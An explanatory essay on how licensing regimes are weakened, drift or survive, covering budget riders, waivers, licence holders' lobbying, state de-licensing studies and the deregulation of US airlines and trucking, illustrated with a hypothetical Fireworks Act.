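The Supreme Court had already changed how courts review agencies' readings of statutes two years earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Since *Chevron* in 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

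Suppose the Fireworks Act applied to any "store", and it was unclear whether this included a lorry parked overnight. Under *Chevron*, one government's board could have included lorries and the next government's board could have left them out, and a court might have accepted both readings. After *Loper Bright*, a court settles the question, and its answer binds later boards. A hostile appointee can no longer weaken the Act by reinterpreting the word, but a sympathetic board also can't extend it to a storage method that parliament didn't foresee unless judges agree that it fits.

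Congress can still give an agency discretion if it does so clearly, for example by requiring "whatever distance the Board considers safe". Under *Loper Bright*, judges must respect such a grant and check only that the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. After *Slaughter*, however, the president can dismiss board members who use that discretion in ways he dislikes. When Congress writes a licensing law, it therefore has to choose between leaving a standard open, which gives future presidents much of the control over it, and fixing it in the statute, where it may become outdated.

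### Weakening a regime while its text stays the same

Every licensing regime stops unlicensed people from doing the licensed activity and issues licences to those who qualify. An opponent who wants more of the activity has to weaken enforcement without disrupting the issuing of licences, and some methods are better suited to this than others.

An agency can be weakened without anyone voting to cut its budget. If the Fireworks Board's budget stays fixed while wages rise by 3% a year, the money that paid for twenty inspectors will pay for about thirteen after fifteen years. If the Board cuts inspectors, more dealers will get away with storing fireworks illegally. If it cuts the staff who process applications, honest dealers will wait longer for their licences.

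Vacancies tend to stop a board's formal decisions first. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, has five seats and needs three members to decide a case. Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025. That left two, and the board lacked a quorum for most of the year. Its staff could keep investigating, but companies and unions that wanted a final ruling had to wait.

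Waivers are more convenient for opponents because they exempt chosen people from the rules and leave the agency running. Many statutes allow waivers for hard cases, but officials can use them much more widely. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required American schools to meet rising targets in reading and mathematics. Congress failed to update the law when the targets became unrealistic. From 2012, the Obama administration gave waivers to more than forty states on its own conditions, which left hardly any state following the law as Congress had written it.

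Officials can also decline to enforce a law. In April 2024 large majorities in Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to act. A company that relies on non-enforcement still takes a risk, since a later president could resume enforcement and penalise the company for what it did in the meantime.

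Congress can weaken enforcement of a law without repealing it by passing a rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids an agency to use money for a particular purpose. A rider lasts only as long as the spending bill, usually a year, but it is easy to renew because Congress has to pass some spending bill to keep the government open. A rider first passed in December 2014 stopped the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct state medical marijuana laws. Growing and selling the drug remained a federal crime, but federal courts could halt prosecutions of people who complied with those state laws.

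### The firearms programme that lost its money

A rider can also make a regime stricter, as happened to people with criminal convictions who tried to regain the right to own a gun. The Gun Control Act of 1968 bars several groups from having firearms, including most people convicted of a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Section 925(c) of the federal criminal code lets them apply for relief, which the government may grant if the applicant is unlikely to be dangerous and relief is not contrary to the public interest. These people in effect need a license to own a gun.

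The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) used to handle the applications. A Senate committee calculated in 1992 that they took up about 40 years of staff time annually, and it wanted the agents to work on violent crime instead. Congress was also unhappy that decisions were inconsistent and that some dangerous people had regained their rights. It didn't repeal section 925(c), but it used budget riders to bar ATF from spending money on the applications. According to the Department of Justice's *Application for Relief from Disabilities Imposed by Federal Laws* (2026), Congress had continued these riders up to January 2026.

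Some applicants turned to the courts, which can review a refusal. The Supreme Court ended that option in *United States v. Bean* (2002). The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice Proposed Rule to Restore Firearms Rights* (2026) explains that the Court held that judges could act only after an actual denial, and ATF had no money to issue denials. People with federal convictions could then regain their rights only through a presidential pardon, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center.

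The riders cut the funding for granting permission but left the ban in place, and police and prosecutors still enforced it. The regime became much stricter for people under the ban. Cutting a licensing office's funding therefore helps those who want to deregulate only if nobody else enforces the licence requirement.

Because section 925(c) was still law, the Trump administration could revive the programme without a new statute. In March 2025 the attorney general took the task away from ATF. The Department of Justice proposed new criteria that July and issued a final rule in August 2026. The department argues that the rider applies only to ATF's budget, and that the statute gives the attorney general the power to grant relief.

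A gun-safety group objected that a separate rider from 1994 forbids the transfer of ATF's functions to other agencies. The Department replied that ATF had only been doing the attorney general's work for him, and that Congress had already stopped ATF from doing that work before passing the 1994 rider.

The Department's reading of the text deserves to be taken seriously, since Congress used broader wording for other riders in the same spending act. The Department also points out that Congress wanted to save ATF's time, which the new arrangement does. But Congress had also complained about dangerous people regaining their rights, and moving the work to another office doesn't by itself address that complaint. The Department's answer is stricter criteria, under which people convicted of violent crimes will normally not qualify.

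The revival started small. The Department of Justice had estimated that about a million people would apply in the first year. A timetable in its *Federal Firearm Rights Restoration* allowed invited candidates to apply from 25 September 2026, the first 5,000 members of the public from 4 November, and 500 more from January 2027. Those 5,500 members of the public were roughly one in 180 of the expected applicants.

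### Policy drift

A regime can also change while officials carry on as before, because circumstances have changed. Galvin and Hacker call this policy drift and distinguish it from two more active processes. In conversion, officials reinterpret an existing rule to serve a new purpose. In layering, legislators leave the old rule in place and add a new one that alters how it works. Drift requires only that nobody updates the rule, although those who benefit from the drift often work hard to block an update.

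Opponents of a law have good reasons to prefer letting it drift out of date to repealing it. Blocking an update takes fewer votes than passing a repeal, and voters are less likely to notice. A campaigner against drift has to persuade people that their lives would have been better under a rule that doesn't exist, which is much harder than pointing to a law that parliament has just abolished. Galvin and Hacker therefore expect interest groups and well-placed politicians to fight over drift while most voters pay little attention. They expect more drift where parties are further apart, where there are more veto points, and where laws don't provide for automatic updates.

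*Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) divides rules that drift into those that contain a fixed number, such as a tax or a weight limit, and those that contain a fixed category, such as "employee". Congress set one such fixed number in 1934, when it imposed a $200 tax on machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns and certain other weapons, which their owners also had to register. The tax was worth more than $4,000 in today's money and put most buyers off. Congress never raised it, and inflation removed about 95% of its value.

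Congress has since gone further, using reconciliation to cut the tax to zero from January 2026 for silencers and short-barrelled guns, though not for machine guns. Supporters had also hoped to end the registration requirement for the newly untaxed weapons, but the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled that this would break the Byrd rule.

Inflation can also make a fixed dollar limit stricter. In 1864 Congress capped lawyers' fees for veterans' benefit claims at $10, to protect Civil War veterans from greedy lawyers. A century later, $10 was too little to hire any lawyer, so the cap left veterans without legal help. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1985, and Congress didn't relax it until 1988.

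Staffing can drift in the same way. *Litigating Policy Drift* reports that the US agency that enforces the minimum wage has about as many investigators as it had in 1948 but six times the caseload.

How quickly a law's fixed categories become outdated depends on changes that are harder to predict than inflation. Unemployment insurance covers employees, so it protects a smaller share of the workforce as more people work for themselves through ride-hailing apps. A licensing law that names a particular technology has the same weakness, because firms may switch to another technology that does the same job but doesn't require a licence.

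People harmed by drift find it difficult to challenge in court. They may struggle to show who harmed them and when, since no official made a decision. Judges often like clear numbers and categories and hesitate to rewrite them, and legislators can deny that they intended the result. *Litigating Policy Drift* also argues that updating is not neutral. Whether people call an old threshold stable or obsolete depends on whether they like what it now does.

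Automatic updating can prevent some drift. For example, Congress fixed the limit on individual donations to election candidates at $1,000 in the 1970s, and inflation had removed more than two-thirds of its value by the time Congress linked the limit to prices in 2002. Such a link works for money because governments publish a price index. No similar index exists for the explosive force of a kilogram of fireworks, so someone would need the power to change the Fireworks Act's 50-kilogram threshold to keep it up to date. That person could also raise the threshold until it exempted most dealers.

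When nobody updates a law, its original backers have to adapt to its weaker effects, and new groups form to represent people it no longer serves. Galvin and Hacker expect the two to clash, because only the original backers are tied to the old law. Both groups usually have to work around the law, often by turning to a part of government their opponents don't control. Of the four fields Galvin and Hacker studied, health care and welfare eventually got major new legislation, but labour law and disability insurance did not.

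## When licence holders defend the licence

The legislators and campaigners who win a licensing law may lose interest in it within a few years, but licence holders usually don't. They have paid to qualify, and they earn more if it stays hard for others to do the same. Political scientists call it policy feedback when an existing policy changes who organises for and against it.

Suppose the Fireworks Act keeps out enough newcomers that each of 300 licensed dealers makes an extra $10,000 a year in profit. The extra $3 million comes from 3 million customers, who each pay $1 more. A dealer who hears that parliament may repeal the Act has good reason to help pay for a lobbyist. Customers have little reason to campaign for repeal, because it would save each of them only $1 a year, little more than the price of a stamp for one letter.

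Licence holders who entered a trade late may fight hardest to keep the licence, even though they have gained least from it. The economist Gordon Tullock explained why in 1975, using taxi licences as an example, and called the problem the transitional gains trap. In 2014 a permit to run a yellow cab in New York cost about $1 million. Drivers who had bought their permits cheaply decades earlier had made a fortune. A driver who borrowed $1 million to buy one made an ordinary living after paying the interest, but would have been ruined if the city had let anyone drive a cab.

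A licence can also be worth money for reasons other than keeping out competitors. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, points out that American health insurers won't reimburse unlicensed practitioners. A therapist might therefore defend the licence to keep patients who pay through insurance.

### People already in the trade

New licensing laws often exempt people who already do the work from the new requirements, which is known as grandfathering. The people most likely to oppose the law then benefit from it, because only newcomers have to pay for the required training.

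The economist William White argues that grandfathering also makes a licence harder to remove than to introduce. When a state starts to license barbers, existing barbers can keep working, so wages rise only slowly, as those barbers retire and fewer people replace them. If the state later drops the licence, newcomers can start cutting hair at once, and wages fall quickly. Barbers therefore stand to lose more in the short term from repeal than they stood to gain in the short term from the original law.

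In *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market*, Han and Kleiner (2017) looked for these slow gains in 13 occupations that every US state licenses, using data from 1940 to 2015. Wages were higher where a licensing law had been in force for longer. People in the occupation also worked slightly longer hours, and their number fell somewhat over the first 30 years. Better training could explain some of the rise in wages, but grandfathered workers, who hadn't needed the training, gained too. They may have benefited from the occupation's better reputation. The results varied a good deal between occupations.

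Established licence holders can raise the requirements for newcomers without having to meet them themselves. In the 1990s American accountants increased the university study needed for a licence from four years to five. Physical therapists once needed a bachelor's degree and now need a doctorate. According to Han and Kleiner, each profession's national association pressed for the change. After a generation, most holders will have met the higher requirements, and they will have more to lose from repeal than their predecessors did.

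Requirements can also fall. A 2025 Cato Institute research brief reports that barbers needed up to three years of training around 1900, and that most states had cut this sharply by the 1930s.

### Stigler's theory and its rival

The best-known theory of why industries want regulation comes from the Chicago economist Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He allowed some exceptions, including heavy taxes on whiskey.

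Stigler thought an industry with political power would usually seek a barrier to entry rather than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Politicians supply the barrier because they need votes and campaign funds. If a legislator turns down ten large industries, each will work to elect someone else, while the voters who each saved a few dollars will hardly notice.

Stigler also gave the example of railways using rules against their rivals. In the early 1930s, they were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

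His evidence on licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had many members, who could vote, and if those members lived in large cities, where they could organise more easily. When he pooled the occupations, only the link with cities was clear. More than half of his separate estimates were statistically insignificant, and he acknowledged that the results were not robust. A critique in ProMarket calls his empirical work crude and adds that several political scientists and historians had already described businesses seeking regulation to hurt their competitors.

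The rival theory is that licensing survives because it protects consumers. A patient can't judge a surgeon before the operation, and a bad surgeon may do harm that a refund can't repair. As long as that is true, legislators have a reason to keep the licence, whether or not surgeons lobby for it.

Both theories predict that surgeons will keep their licence, so its survival doesn't help us choose between them. Their predictions differ for occupations that pose little danger. If licences last because they protect consumers, legislators should be willing to repeal them in these occupations, and the people who object should be customers or safety groups. If Stigler is right, these licences should last as long as their holders are organised, and the holders should be the ones who object. A more direct test would be whether customers suffered more harm after a repeal, but repeals have been so rare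 that this is hard to study.

### How licensing spread

Before the American Civil War, doctors, lawyers and ship pilots were the only occupations that needed a licence in the modern sense, according to Wright's *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*. All three can do serious harm, which fits the consumer-protection theory. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces what happened next, using a database of state and federal laws on more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. In 1950 about 6% of American workers were in occupations that required a licence, and now over 20% are.

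They found support for both theories. They used descriptions of each occupation's tasks to score how serious a worker's mistakes could be. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher was about seven percentage points more likely to be state-regulated in 2020. States also tended to regulate the riskier occupations first, and later laws increasingly covered work where the case for protecting the public was weaker.

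States were also more likely to regulate occupations that faced more competition from immigrants. During the mass migration from Europe, immigrants tended to settle where people from their country already lived, and to do the same kinds of work as those people. Carollo and colleagues used these patterns to predict, independently of local conditions, which occupations in each state would face more competition. The arrival of more immigrants did not in itself make barbering or plumbing more dangerous, so this is good evidence that existing workers wanted protection from competitors.

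Organising helped practitioners get licensing laws. Across nine large occupations, including dentists, architects and estate agents, the chance that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after practitioners founded a state professional association. Founding a national association had no such direct effect. Some practitioners may have founded a state association because they already expected a law, so the 20-point figure may overstate the associations' effect.

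Other findings fit either theory. Before 1940, states regulated an occupation sooner if it had more members. Stigler would have attributed this to the members' votes. Carollo and colleagues think a licensing board has fixed costs that are only worth paying once an occupation is large enough.

Their model also shows why lobbying by practitioners doesn't prove that a licence is useless. If a licence improves the quality of the work, customers will pay more for that work, and if it keeps out competitors, prices rise whether or not quality improves. Practitioners gain either way, so they have reason to support good rules as well as bad ones. Consumers have rarely organised in favour of licensing, even for occupations where it probably helps them.

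States rarely repealed licensing laws, permanently ending fewer than 5% of the policies in the database. Legislators directly repealed only some of these, and others ended because of court rulings or expiry dates. Over half of the weaker laws, which only required registration or protected a job title, were eventually replaced by full licensing. Carollo and colleagues see this as a sign that the interests of legislators and existing workers produce rules that are too strict.

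The low repeal rate is weaker evidence for Stigler than it first appears. Many of the repeals came after the occupation had almost vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. The few remaining horseshoers can't have had much influence, so their licence probably survived because nobody bothered to remove it. Freitas-Groff's work on referendums suggests that many policies last for this reason. To see whether licence holders protect their licences, we need to look at cases where someone tried to take one away.

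### Eight repeals in forty years

Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched for occupations that had stopped needing a state licence over the previous 40 years or so. They found eight cases:

| Occupation and state | Licence ended |
|---|---|
| Naturopaths, Virginia | 1972 |
| Private investigators, Colorado | 1977 |
| Watchmakers, Wisconsin | 1979 |
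| Funeral directors, Colorado | 1981 |
| Barbers, Alabama | 1983 |
| Watchmakers, Minnesota | 1983 |
| Egg candlers, Colorado | 1994 |
| Interior designers, Alabama | 2004 |

(An egg candler holds eggs up to a light to check their contents.) Courts ended two of the eight licences, those for private investigators and interior designers, so legislators ended at most six. The count may be too low because nobody keeps a central record of repeals.

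In four cases, people later tried to bring the licence back. The gap varied widely, although Thornton and Timmons describe these attempts as following soon afterwards. Within a year, Colorado's private investigators had formed an association to seek a new law. Virginia didn't review the question until 2005, 33 years after the licence ended.

From 1973, new barbers in Alabama needed 1,500 hours of training, and the reported number of barbers soon fell sharply. The state stopped licensing barbers in 1983. A bill to restore licensing failed in 2000, but another became law in 2013. Cosmetologists, who needed a licence throughout, had supported barber licensing for decades. This makes sense if customers see barbers and cosmetologists as interchangeable, because an unlicensed barber can undercut a cosmetologist who has paid for 1,500 hours of training.

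In 1972 Virginia stopped requiring licences for naturopaths, who treat patients with diet, exercise and natural remedies. Only four had one at the time. When legislators considered restoring the requirement in 2011, the state's medical society lobbied against the bill, which went no further. Its doctors argued that naturopaths had much less training and that a licence would confuse patients. They also had a financial interest in opposing the bill, since a licence would have made naturopaths look more like doctors. Licence holders may therefore oppose a licence for a competitor, even though they will defend their own.

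In Colorado, the main opponent of bringing back the funeral directors' licence was a state office that reviews proposals for new licences. It repeatedly concluded that there was no evidence a licensing board would improve oversight, and supporters of the licence lobbied for decades without success. Then, in 2023, investigators found nearly 200 decaying bodies at a funeral home in the town of Penrose. The following year Colorado passed a law to license funeral directors again from 2027. The scandal brought the licence back, as the consumer-protection theory would predict.

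Failed bills are the clearest evidence that holders protect their licences. In January 2012 an Indiana legislator proposed to end licensing for barbers, cosmetologists and several other occupations. Opponents, chiefly cosmetologists, called it the "right to work for less" bill. They warned that the state would lose over $1 million in fees and that beauty schools would leave. The sponsor withdrew the bill after a week. Thornton and Timmons found nine states that had recently tried to end licences for whole groups of occupations and had almost always failed. Even when a state's own reviewers recommended ending a licence, legislators usually kept it.

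### Repeals since 2015

States have recently dropped licences much more often than the earlier count of eight repeals in 40 years suggests. *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons, 2021), which updates that count, found 35 more between 2015 and 2020. That is about seven a year, compared with one every five years before. Rhode Island accounted for more than half of them, but the other states together still averaged about three a year.

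Opposition to licensing had become better organised. In 2015 the Obama administration published a report on the costs of licensing, and many of the state bills came from legislatures with Republican majorities. Campaigners and officials were now arguing against licensing, which individual customers had little reason to do themselves.

Many of the licences that ended had few or no holders to defend them. In 1989, Idaho created a board to license cemeterians, who study and preserve cemeteries. Over the next three decades, nobody joined the board and it issued no licences. The state's only certified medication assistant had reportedly stopped working in the field, and all 30 of its licensed athlete agents had out-of-state addresses. Idaho's weighmasters, who weigh goods for sale, were an exception, because ending their licence affected 700 to 900 businesses.

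Rhode Island ended 20 licences in a single budget act. This probably made the licences harder to defend, because legislators have to pass a budget and an occupation that objected would have had to get its own repeal taken out of a much larger bill. Several of the licences also covered assistants and instructors, whose employers may have welcomed a wider choice of staff.

An organised occupation can lose its protection from competitors, as Florida's interior designers did. The state's House voted in 2011 to deregulate 14 occupations, including theirs, but the Senate rejected the bill. Similar bills died in committee in 2013. Many designers testified against later versions, but one passed in 2020. Anyone in Florida can now do the work, but only people who meet the state's requirements can call themselves a "registered interior designer", a title that may still attract customers.

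Some states have made a licence easier to get without abolishing it. Missouri used to require hair braiders to hold a cosmetology licence. Braiders challenged the rule in court and lost, but Klein (2022) credits their lawsuit and others like it with building public support for reform. In 2018 Missouri created a separate licence for braiders, which costs $20 and requires watching a four-to-six-hour training video. The new licence does much less to keep people out of the trade. In 2019 Arizona became the first state to recognise other states' occupational licences generally, which also weakens licence holders' protection from competitors.

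Reform bills have continued to fail since 2020, when the newer count ends. A Texas bill to deregulate several occupations, filed in January 2025, was referred to a committee that March and went no further, according to LegiScan's *TX HB1817* (2025).

### When holders become defenders

Licence holders are most likely to protect a regime when there are many of them, they have spent a lot to qualify, they have a local organisation, and the licence actually keeps out competitors. Cosmetologists in Indiana met all four conditions, while cemeterians in Idaho met none.

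A larger group of licence holders has more votes, but each holder is also more tempted to leave the lobbying to others. A dealer who pays nothing towards a lobbyist still keeps the licence if the lobbyist succeeds. Economists call this free riding, and a professional association reduces it by collecting fees and providing services that only members can use. The association also needs to be active where legislators decide, which for most American occupations is the state capital.

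Licence holders gain from limits on entry only if officials enforce them. Michigan stopped licensing house painters and decorators in 2017, and Kukaev and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that most had been ignoring the requirement. Painters who had paid for a licence still had to compete with people who hadn't. Opponents who can't repeal a licensing regime may therefore be able to weaken support for it by cutting enforcement first, because licence holders then have less reason to defend it.

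It also matters how well a licence's opponents are organised. Stigler noticed that licensed occupations tended to serve the general public, while businesses that employ an occupation have a reason to resist paying more for it. Veterinarians, who had a well-defined group of customers in livestock farmers, got their licences later in states with a lot of livestock. Even holders who seem well placed to defend a licence can lose, as American airlines did in 1978. It is uncertain whether a few large AI developers would defend one at all.

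### The same licence with a different purpose

Licence holders may keep a regime in place long after its original supporters have gone, but they may want it for different reasons from the original supporters. The opponents of Indiana's bill warned about wages, fee revenue and beauty schools, which have little to do with protecting customers from bad haircuts or dirty scissors.

Holders may also try to extend a licence to work that poses little danger. Incompetent embalming can be a health risk, but selling coffins doesn't seem to be. Louisiana nevertheless allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell them. When monks near New Orleans began selling wooden coffins they had made, the state's funeral board ordered them to stop. The monks sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in 2013.

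Existing licence holders benefit from strict entry rules, but inspections cost them money. In the fireworks case, the dealers might campaign for longer training courses and higher application fees while asking the Board to inspect their warehouses less often. If they got both, the Fireworks Act would remain in force and become stricter for newcomers, but the families living next to the warehouses would be less safe.

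## How airline and trucking licensing was abolished

By the end of 1980 Congress had passed laws that removed most of the protection licensing gave American airlines and trucking companies. It later closed the two agencies that had issued the licences. In 1975 both industries had seemed well placed to keep their licences, because they had strong trade associations, unionised workers who wanted the same rules, and licences that kept out competitors.

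### What the licences controlled

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. An airline that wanted a new route had to convince the board that "public convenience and necessity" required it, and its rivals could object that passengers already had enough flights. Elizabeth Bailey writes in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that the board admitted no new major airlines between 1938, when Congress created it, and 1976. Bailey joined the board in 1977 and helped dismantle it, so she is not a neutral source.

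The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) regulated trucking in a similar way. Congress created it in 1887 to protect farmers and merchants from railway monopolies. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 104-176* (1995), Congress added trucks in 1935, after the railways complained of unfair competition. A trucking company needed a certificate that listed its routes and the goods it could carry. It also had to file its prices with the government 30 days in advance. A newcomer could buy another company's route, but the price was often astronomical, according to the trade publication *The Trucker*.

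The licence holders gained most from these rules, as Stigler's theory predicts, but they had to share the gains with some workers and customers. Truck drivers in the Teamsters union earned higher wages than they could have got elsewhere, and small towns kept air services that would have lost money without a subsidy.

### How the rules came down

Economists had doubted the case for airline licensing since at least 1962, when Richard Caves found no sign that airlines had to be large to be efficient, and so no need for the government to control entry. Better evidence came from California and Texas, which were big enough to support airlines that flew only within the state, where the CAB had no power. Michael Levine in 1965 and William Jordan in 1970 found that airlines flying only within California charged about half as much as those the CAB licensed, and most of them made a profit. Southwest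 Airlines also made money on low fares within Texas from the early 1970s.

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that turned these findings into a political issue. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, collected the evidence. Bailey describes one of his comparisons, in which Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 for the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, while CAB-licensed airlines charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. The California fare was 47% lower per mile.

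Much of the difference in fares came from the number of passengers on each flight. American Airlines put 121 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 55% of them, or about 67 seats. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in the same aircraft and filled 60%, or about 95. If the two flights cost the same to run, Pacific Southwest's cost per passenger was 30% lower, which explains most but not all of the gap.

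Breyer chose the comparison to persuade people, but the airlines had a chance to challenge it. Their trade association could explain only about $6 of the gap, which was $20 to $30 on most routes. The two routes carried similar numbers of passengers, and the government's aviation officials found that weather added nothing to the cost.

Congress deregulated air cargo first. The board had limited Federal Express to planes that carried no more than 7,500 pounds, and in 1975 it refused to let the company operate five larger ones. On busy routes, Federal Express had to send several small planes at once. The passenger airlines were preoccupied with their own part of the reform bill and stayed silent about cargo, so Congress split off the cargo provisions and passed them in 1977. Federal Express's shipments grew by 38% in 1978, compared with 15% the year before, and the chaos some people had predicted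 didn't happen.

In the summer of 1977 Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written the leading work on regulation, became chairman of the CAB and began loosening its rules before Congress acted. The board let airlines offer large discounts on off-peak flights before it let them raise any fares, so passengers saw the benefits first. It then asked airlines to show why it should not open underused airports, such as Newark and Chicago's Midway, to any company that wanted to fly there. Bailey says the board chose changes that would benefit both the industry and the public, to make Congress more comfortable with a bill.

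The Senate passed the bill in April 1978 by 83 votes to 9, and President Carter signed it on 24 October, a date the Library of Congress (2022) confirms. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* set a timetable:

- On 31 December 1981, airlines would no longer have to show that a new service met the test of public convenience and necessity, although they would still have to be "fit, willing, and able" to provide it.
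- On 1 January 1983, the board would lose its power over domestic fares.
- On 1 January 1985, the board itself would cease to exist.

The 1978 Act required the board to advise Congress by January 1984 on whether it should continue, but the board would close unless Congress passed a new law. Congress still had to reassign some of the board's duties, as the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in *Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980). Congress did so in the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*, three months before the board was due to close. The 1978 Act also barred states from regulating the fares, routes or services of interstate airlines, so the airlines could not rebuild their protection one state at a time.

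Trucking took longer. In 1975 President Ford's White House proposed a bill to make it much easier to enter the industry, but Congress did not pass it. The ICC then began to loosen its rules on its own. It approved about 70% of applications for permanent operating authority in the 1976 fiscal year and 97% in 1980, according to GAO figures.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 wrote much of this into law. Instead of proving that the public needed their service, applicants now had to show that they were fit and that the service would be useful. Objectors had to prove that it would be against the public interest. Regulators could no longer refuse a license solely because an established company would lose business. In most cases a company could object only if it was already licensed to carry the same traffic and had carried it, or tried to win it, in the past year. According to the Senate Commerce Committee,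 25,000 trucking companies started between 1982 and 1990.

The ICC lasted 15 years after losing its main purpose. Its staff fell from nearly 2,000 in 1980 to about 300 in 1995. Congress then provided no funding for the agency beyond 31 December 1995, although it had not yet agreed on a law to close it. The Senate committee wrote its bill in response to that deadline. The *ICC Termination Act of 1995* abolished the commission. A new Surface Transportation Board took over most of its remaining railway work, and the Department of Transportation took over the licensing of truckers. Companies that carry other people's goods between states still need federal authority, but the government no longer considers whether the country already has enough of these companies when granting it.

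### Why the licence holders lost

In *The Politics of Deregulation*, a 1985 study of airlines, trucking and telecommunications, Derthick and Quirk asked how a widely shared public interest had prevailed over the interests of powerful companies and unions. They gave much of the credit to ideas. Economists of different political views agreed that the rules raised prices, and politicians as different as Kennedy and Ford could use that agreement to show voters they were doing something about inflation. If this is right, reform can succeed even when licence holders are profitable and united, but it needs a simple, well-supported argument and leaders who expect to benefit from making it.

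This explanation doesn't fit the timing well, because Caves published his criticism 16 years before Congress acted. High inflation in the 1970s helps to explain the delay, since it made lower prices more attractive to politicians, but then inflation deserves some of the credit for the reform. The explanation also fits shipping poorly. In 1995 the Senate Commerce Committee voted for a plan to close the ICC and, a year later, the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping. Congress dropped the second part of the plan, and the commission still licenses ocean freight forwarders. Derthick and Quirk studied three industries in which reform succeeded, so it is harder to tell from their work how often good arguments fail.

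The economist Sam Peltzman looked for the answer in the industries' profits. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), he judged Stigler's theory, which he had helped to develop, by what had happened since. If regulation exists to benefit producers, it should end when those benefits shrink.

Baily's *Summary of the Papers* (1989), an editor's account of Peltzman's argument, describes how regulation could have lost its value to the airlines. They couldn't compete by cutting fares, so they added flights, and the share of seats they filled fell from 63% in the 1950s to 48% in the early 1970s. Suppose a flight costs $2,400 to run, the plane has 100 seats, and regulators have set the fare at $50. With 63 passengers, the airline makes $750. With 48, it breaks even. Until the late 1960s, regulation had been worth about 10% of revenue to the airlines and their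 workers, but Peltzman thought that by 1978 it was worth nothing to the companies.

Railways fit Peltzman's account best. Regulation eventually cost them more than it brought in, and after a series of bankruptcies in the early 1970s they supported their own deregulation. Trucking fits it badly, as he accepted, because unionised drivers earned over 30% more than they otherwise would have, and their advantage was growing when Congress deregulated the industry.

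The airline case is weaker than Peltzman thought. At the meeting where he presented the paper, Levine, who had worked for Kahn at the board, and the economist Roger Noll argued that the gains from airline regulation had been rising. Most of the large airlines also fought the bill, which is odd if they no longer profited from regulation. They may have feared that competition would cause them losses, as it would for an airline that paid high wages and had to match Southwest's fares. That is a reasonable explanation, but it means regulation still had some value to them.

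It is also unclear whether companies' or workers' gains should count, which makes Peltzman's theory hard to prove wrong. He treated the drivers' high wages as evidence against his theory in trucking, but he thought the airlines' losses mattered more than any gains their unions still enjoyed. If he had treated company profits as decisive in both industries, trucking would have fitted the theory better, because trucking companies were not doing especially well either.

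Other accounts emphasise splits among the licence holders. The Hoover Institution lists a "fracture" among regulation's organised defenders as one of five circumstances behind airline deregulation, most of which it says few people could have predicted. On this view, reform should come first where some licence holders want to expand and their licences prevent it. Air cargo is an example, since the cargo airlines wanted bigger planes and more routes. United, the largest passenger airline, also came to support reform, because the board had tended to give new routes to its smaller rivals.

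But the main trucking associations and the Teamsters opposed the 1980 Act together, and it passed anyway. A split within an industry can also result from reform. Once Kahn's board had started to open routes, an airline that expected the old system to end could do better by bargaining over the new law than by opposing it.

Trucking deregulation is hard to explain without the ICC's own decisions. A minority of senators could have blocked a bill, but they couldn't make the commission refuse applicants. By 1980 the commission was approving nearly all applicants, so blocking the bill would not have preserved the old system. The 1980 Act suggests that the truckers' allies understood this. It warns the commission not to exceed its powers, and it forbids findings of public convenience and necessity based on general rulemaking, so the commission could not open a whole class of routes at once.

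The agencies changed direction largely because Presidents Ford and Carter appointed people who wanted reform. This supports Derthick and Quirk's emphasis on leadership, though the leaders needed the power to appoint officials as well as good arguments.

### Why the safety licences survived

Airlines still needed safety licences after the CAB closed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has continued to approve aircraft designs, license pilots and certify that each airline can operate safely. The 1978 Act made safety the highest priority in air commerce. It also required an annual report on whether deregulation was affecting safety, with figures on accidents, violations and the staff needed to enforce the rules.

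The economists' criticism of the CAB did not apply to safety licences. Passengers can decide whether a cheaper ticket is worth a more crowded plane, but they can't inspect the engines. Cheap fares in California showed that the CAB was keeping prices high, but had no bearing on whether pilots needed training. Keeping the safety rules also helped the reformers, who could tell worried legislators that an airline tempted to save money on maintenance would still have to satisfy the FAA.

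Abolishing licensing was easier because the agencies that ran it had little responsibility for safety. A separate agency had been responsible for air safety since 1958, and Congress had moved almost all of the Interstate Commerce Commission's safety work to the Department of Transportation in 1967. Congress could therefore close the Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board without voting on safety. If one agency had controlled both fares and safety, the airlines could have cited the most recent crash as a reason to keep all of its powers.

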